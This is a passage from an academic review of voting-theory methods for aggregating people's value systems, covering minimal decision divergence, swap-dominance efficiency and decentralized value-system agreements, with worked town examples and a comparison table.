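Adding decisions narrows the range. If the town adds a choice in which security wins only when its weight is above 0.6, all three residents side with liberty, so the best weights are now between 0.5 and 0.6. The consensus therefore depends on who writes the list and what they include. This matters less for a participatory budget, where the proposals are known, than for a value system the town wants to apply to future questions. Abia Alonso recommends the action-oriented rule for the first and the value-oriented rule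 for the second.

With two values and an odd number of members, the ℓp rule at $p = 1$ minimises the number of disagreements for every possible list of two-way choices. In each choice, people whose security weight is above some threshold choose one proposal, and people below it choose the other. The rule picks the median weight, which is always on the majority's side of the threshold. However, the same rule gave four residents out of ten no influence.

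With three or more values, minimising decision divergence can amount to applying the Kemeny rule to the values. Suppose the town lists one action for each value, scoring +1 under that value and 0 under the others, and must choose between each pair of actions. A resident chooses the security action over the liberty action exactly when they give security more weight. The number of decisions on which two residents differ is then the number of pairs of values they order differently, which is Kemeny's distance. In this case the principle has all the drawbacks of the Kemeny rule, including its sensitivity to splitting a value in two.

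Counting decisions also conflicts with independence for weights. If fairness is added to the three residents' list of values and everyone gives it zero weight, then by the averaging theorem, independence gives each resident a fixed share of influence, unless the rule gives weight to values that nobody supports. At least one resident must have a share of one third or more. If that resident is the one who cares only about liberty, security gets a weight of at most 0.34, and the town chooses the park against the wishes of the other two.

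Two residents are almost indifferent between the lights and the park, and the third cares a great deal, so it isn't obvious that the town should side with the majority. Counting decisions treats a preference of 0.51 to 0.49 like one of 1 to 0, which discards the information that weights were supposed to add.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a similar count to judge how well a set of value systems describes a society. They group people into clusters, each with its own value system, and measure how representative those systems are. Representativeness is 1 minus the average share of comparisons between courses of action on which a person disagrees with their cluster's value system. Giving everyone their own cluster would make representativeness perfect, so they balance it against conciseness, the smallest share of comparisons on which any two clusters' value systems disagree. A solution with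 two nearly identical clusters therefore scores badly on conciseness.

The algorithm was tested on simulated people. In a firefighting task with 15 people and two values, it achieved a representativeness of 0.968 with four or five clusters, compared with 0.922 for an existing method. In a driving task with 28 people and three values, the figures were 0.908 and 0.890. The simulated people's preferences followed weighted sums of shared judgements, as the algorithm assumes, so the results don't show how well it would describe a real group of people.

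### Swap-dominance efficiency

The second property comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system for choosing between outcomes in ethical dilemmas. The system uses data from the Moral Machine website, where 1,303,778 people made about 18 million comparisons between outcomes of accidents involving self-driving cars. It learns a model of each voter, merges these into a single model of society, and uses that model to predict how society would rank the options in a new dilemma. A voting rule then picks the winner.

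Swap-dominance efficiency is meant to avoid the need to defend one voting rule against all the others. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking with A above B, at least as many people hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule is swap-dominance efficient if, whenever A swap-dominates B and the rule picks B, it also picks A.

Any anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule has this property. Suppose such a rule picked B and not A, although A swap-dominates B.

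1. Wherever more people hold a ranking with A above B than hold its swapped version, let the surplus voters swap the two options.
2. This only raises B and lowers A, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses.
3. But the new profile is the old one with the names of A and B exchanged. By neutrality, A must now win, which contradicts step 2.

The property is therefore no stronger than classical axioms, and it applies to very few cases. In the 60-resident example used for the Kemeny rule, 42 residents put liberty above fairness and 18 put fairness above liberty. Liberty still doesn't swap-dominate fairness, because 10 residents rank fairness first, security second and liberty third, and only 2 hold the same ranking with liberty and fairness swapped. No value here swap-dominates any other, so any of them could win without violating the property.

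Noothigattu and colleagues derive a stronger result from swap-dominance efficiency by assuming that each voter's utility for an option differs from a typical value only by random noise, which is independent across options. The option with the highest typical utility then swap-dominates all the others. It is therefore a winner under every voting rule with the property, so the choice among those rules hardly matters.

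But these models rule out the disagreements that make the choice of rule difficult. They imply that, of any two options, one swap-dominates the other. Suppose 60 residents of a town rank security first, liberty second and fairness third, and 40 hold the reverse ranking. Liberty neither swap-dominates the other values nor is swap-dominated by them, so such a model can't represent the town. When the system merges the two camps into a single model, it treats them as one society whose members differ only by chance, and the voting rules give the same result for that society.

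Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, examined two weaker kinds of dominance, which apply more often and therefore demand more of a rule:

- Position dominance: for every $k$, at least as many people rank A among their top $k$ options as rank B there. Borda's rule and all other rules that award points by position never pick a dominated option without also picking the one that dominates it.
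- Majority dominance: at least as many people prefer A to B as prefer B to A. The Kemeny rule and several other well-known rules fail this version. In the 60-resident example, the Kemeny rule puts liberty first, although security beats liberty by 33 to 27.

Cycles make majority dominance so demanding. With Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings, each value loses to another, so a rule that picks one of them has to pick all three. The Schwartz rule, which selects the smallest group of options that no outside option beats, passes the test by picking all three. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that many of these rules agree when preferences follow models like those of Noothigattu and colleagues, and extend the result to a wider family of probability distributions. The same objection applies to those models.

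Both papers also study stability. When some options become unavailable, a stable rule picks exactly the original winners that remain, if there are any. Borda's rule is stable under the two models that Noothigattu and colleagues use, but not in general. In the earlier example with five residents, dropping privacy from the list moved security ahead of liberty.

Swap-dominance efficiency conflicts with excluding cruel values. If every resident ranks cruelty first, cruelty swap-dominates everything else, so an efficient rule must select it. Apart from that conflict, the property has little to do with morality. Its definition uses only rankings, not judgement functions, so it doesn't supply the structure that Abia Alonso and colleagues found missing from the classical axioms.

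### Agreements that each member can accept

The ℓp rule, the only published method that Abia Alonso and colleagues knew of in 2025, always produces a single consensus, which may satisfy hardly anyone in a divided town. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that allows several agreements instead. Each person submits a value system and two bounds, one on how far an agreement may depart from their judgements and the other on how far it may depart from their weights. The method aims to divide people into groups, each with a common value system within all its members' bounds.

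The method works in steps:

1. It links two people if their value systems are close enough for both of them.
2. Each person moves a little towards the people they are linked to, and is also pulled back towards their own original value system.
3. The method breaks links between people who are now too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.
4. It repeats the last two steps, gradually weakening the pull back, until everyone in a linked group has the same value system.

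No central authority has to see everyone's answers, because people share them only with those they might be linked to. (In the experiments, however, everybody could find everybody else.)

People resist changes more strongly on values they care about. If someone gives a value a weight of $w$, their resistance to moving their judgement on it by a distance $x$ is $(x/(1-w))^2$. For example, two friends rate private cars 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. The first friend's resistance to moving the rating by one point is 6.25, and the second's is about 2.

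Each group adopts the value system with the lowest total cost for its members. If Ella's and Farid's bounds let them form a group, minimising this cost lets each mostly keep their own judgement on the value they care about. Their agreement gives the gun proposal 0.41, which respects their shared verdict but is more favourable to guns than either of them is.

The cost formula can also go wrong. Suppose that Ana gives security 0.6, liberty 0.3 and fairness 0.1, and a second resident gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If they form a group, the formula selects an agreement that gives about 0.42 to security, 0.58 to liberty and nothing to fairness. Both residents resist losing weight on their favourite value so strongly that fairness loses all its weight, although both gave it 0.1. An action that scores +1 under fairness and -0.1 under the other two would get 0.01 from each resident and -0.1 from their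 agreement. This breaks action-level unanimity even though the two share all their judgements.

### Does the method keep its promise?

The method doesn't guarantee that agreements stay within people's bounds. Its rule for keeping links compares two people's current positions and doesn't check how far either has moved from where they started. Suppose four residents have the same weights and disagree about only one judgement, which they put at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each will accept a change of up to 0.25. Each is linked to the next, so with small enough steps all four converge on 0.3. The first and last residents have moved by 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 they agreed to. A final check against everyone's original answers would catch this.

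Even with such a check, the requirement is easy to meet, because everyone can form a group of one. It becomes demanding only if the town also wants few groups, and then somebody has to decide how many to allow. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also say that the bounds implement minimal decision divergence, but the bounds are only loosely connected to decisions. The resident who gave security 0.51 would barely notice a change to 0.49, yet that change would switch her choice from the lights to the park.

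Both case studies use data that Lera-Leri and colleagues had also used: the Dutch energy consultation, here with 876 participants, and the European Values Study, with 36 countries. Nobody had asked the participants how far they would concede. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues instead gave everyone the same bounds, based on how far apart the participants' value systems were:

| Bounds based on | Groups in the Dutch consultation | Groups of European countries |
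|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile of distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not tested |

With the tightest bounds, the Dutch participants formed one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member. The average distance between members' weights was 0.08 with eight groups, compared with 0.25 with everyone in one group. The groups' policy preferences differed sharply. One group's favourite policy, making the municipality a sustainable energy supplier for the whole country, came last in another group.

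With median bounds, the European countries split into a mainly western group that leans towards permissiveness and a mainly eastern group, joined by Italy and Portugal, that leans towards religiosity. The paper reports that the more religious group judges both divorce and adoption by homosexual couples more favourably. This is probably a labelling mistake, because in Abia Alonso's figures from the same survey, the average judgement of divorce is -0.01 among religious respondents and 0.51 among permissive ones. Whichever label is right, both groups judge divorce more favourably than adoption.

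Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found that people were much better off under their method than under the ℓp rule at $p = 1$ or $p = \infty$. But they measured this with the same quantity that their method minimises, and dividing people into more groups lowers that quantity almost automatically, so the comparison doesn't show that residents would prefer the result.

Several agreements are most useful when different groups can live under different decisions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if the members of each group live close together. A decision that binds everyone, such as a gun law, would need a single consensus.

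| Proposal | Formal status | Known rule | Known conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal decision divergence | Precise once somebody has listed the actions and chosen whether to compare scores or decisions; may not fix a unique value system | For scores, the action-oriented rule, which includes averaging at $p = 2$. For two-way decisions, the median with two values, or the Kemeny rule if each action serves one value | Independence for weights, if it counts decisions; action-level unanimity, under the action-oriented rule at $p = 1$ |
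| Swap-dominance efficiency | Precise; follows from anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity | Borda's rule, the Kemeny rule and most other common voting rules | Excluding a value that everyone ranks first |
| Acceptability to each member | Precise, but trivial if everyone may form a group of one | Decentralised agreements aim at it, but need a final check of members' bounds | A single consensus, if bounds are tight; action-level unanimity, under the published cost formula |
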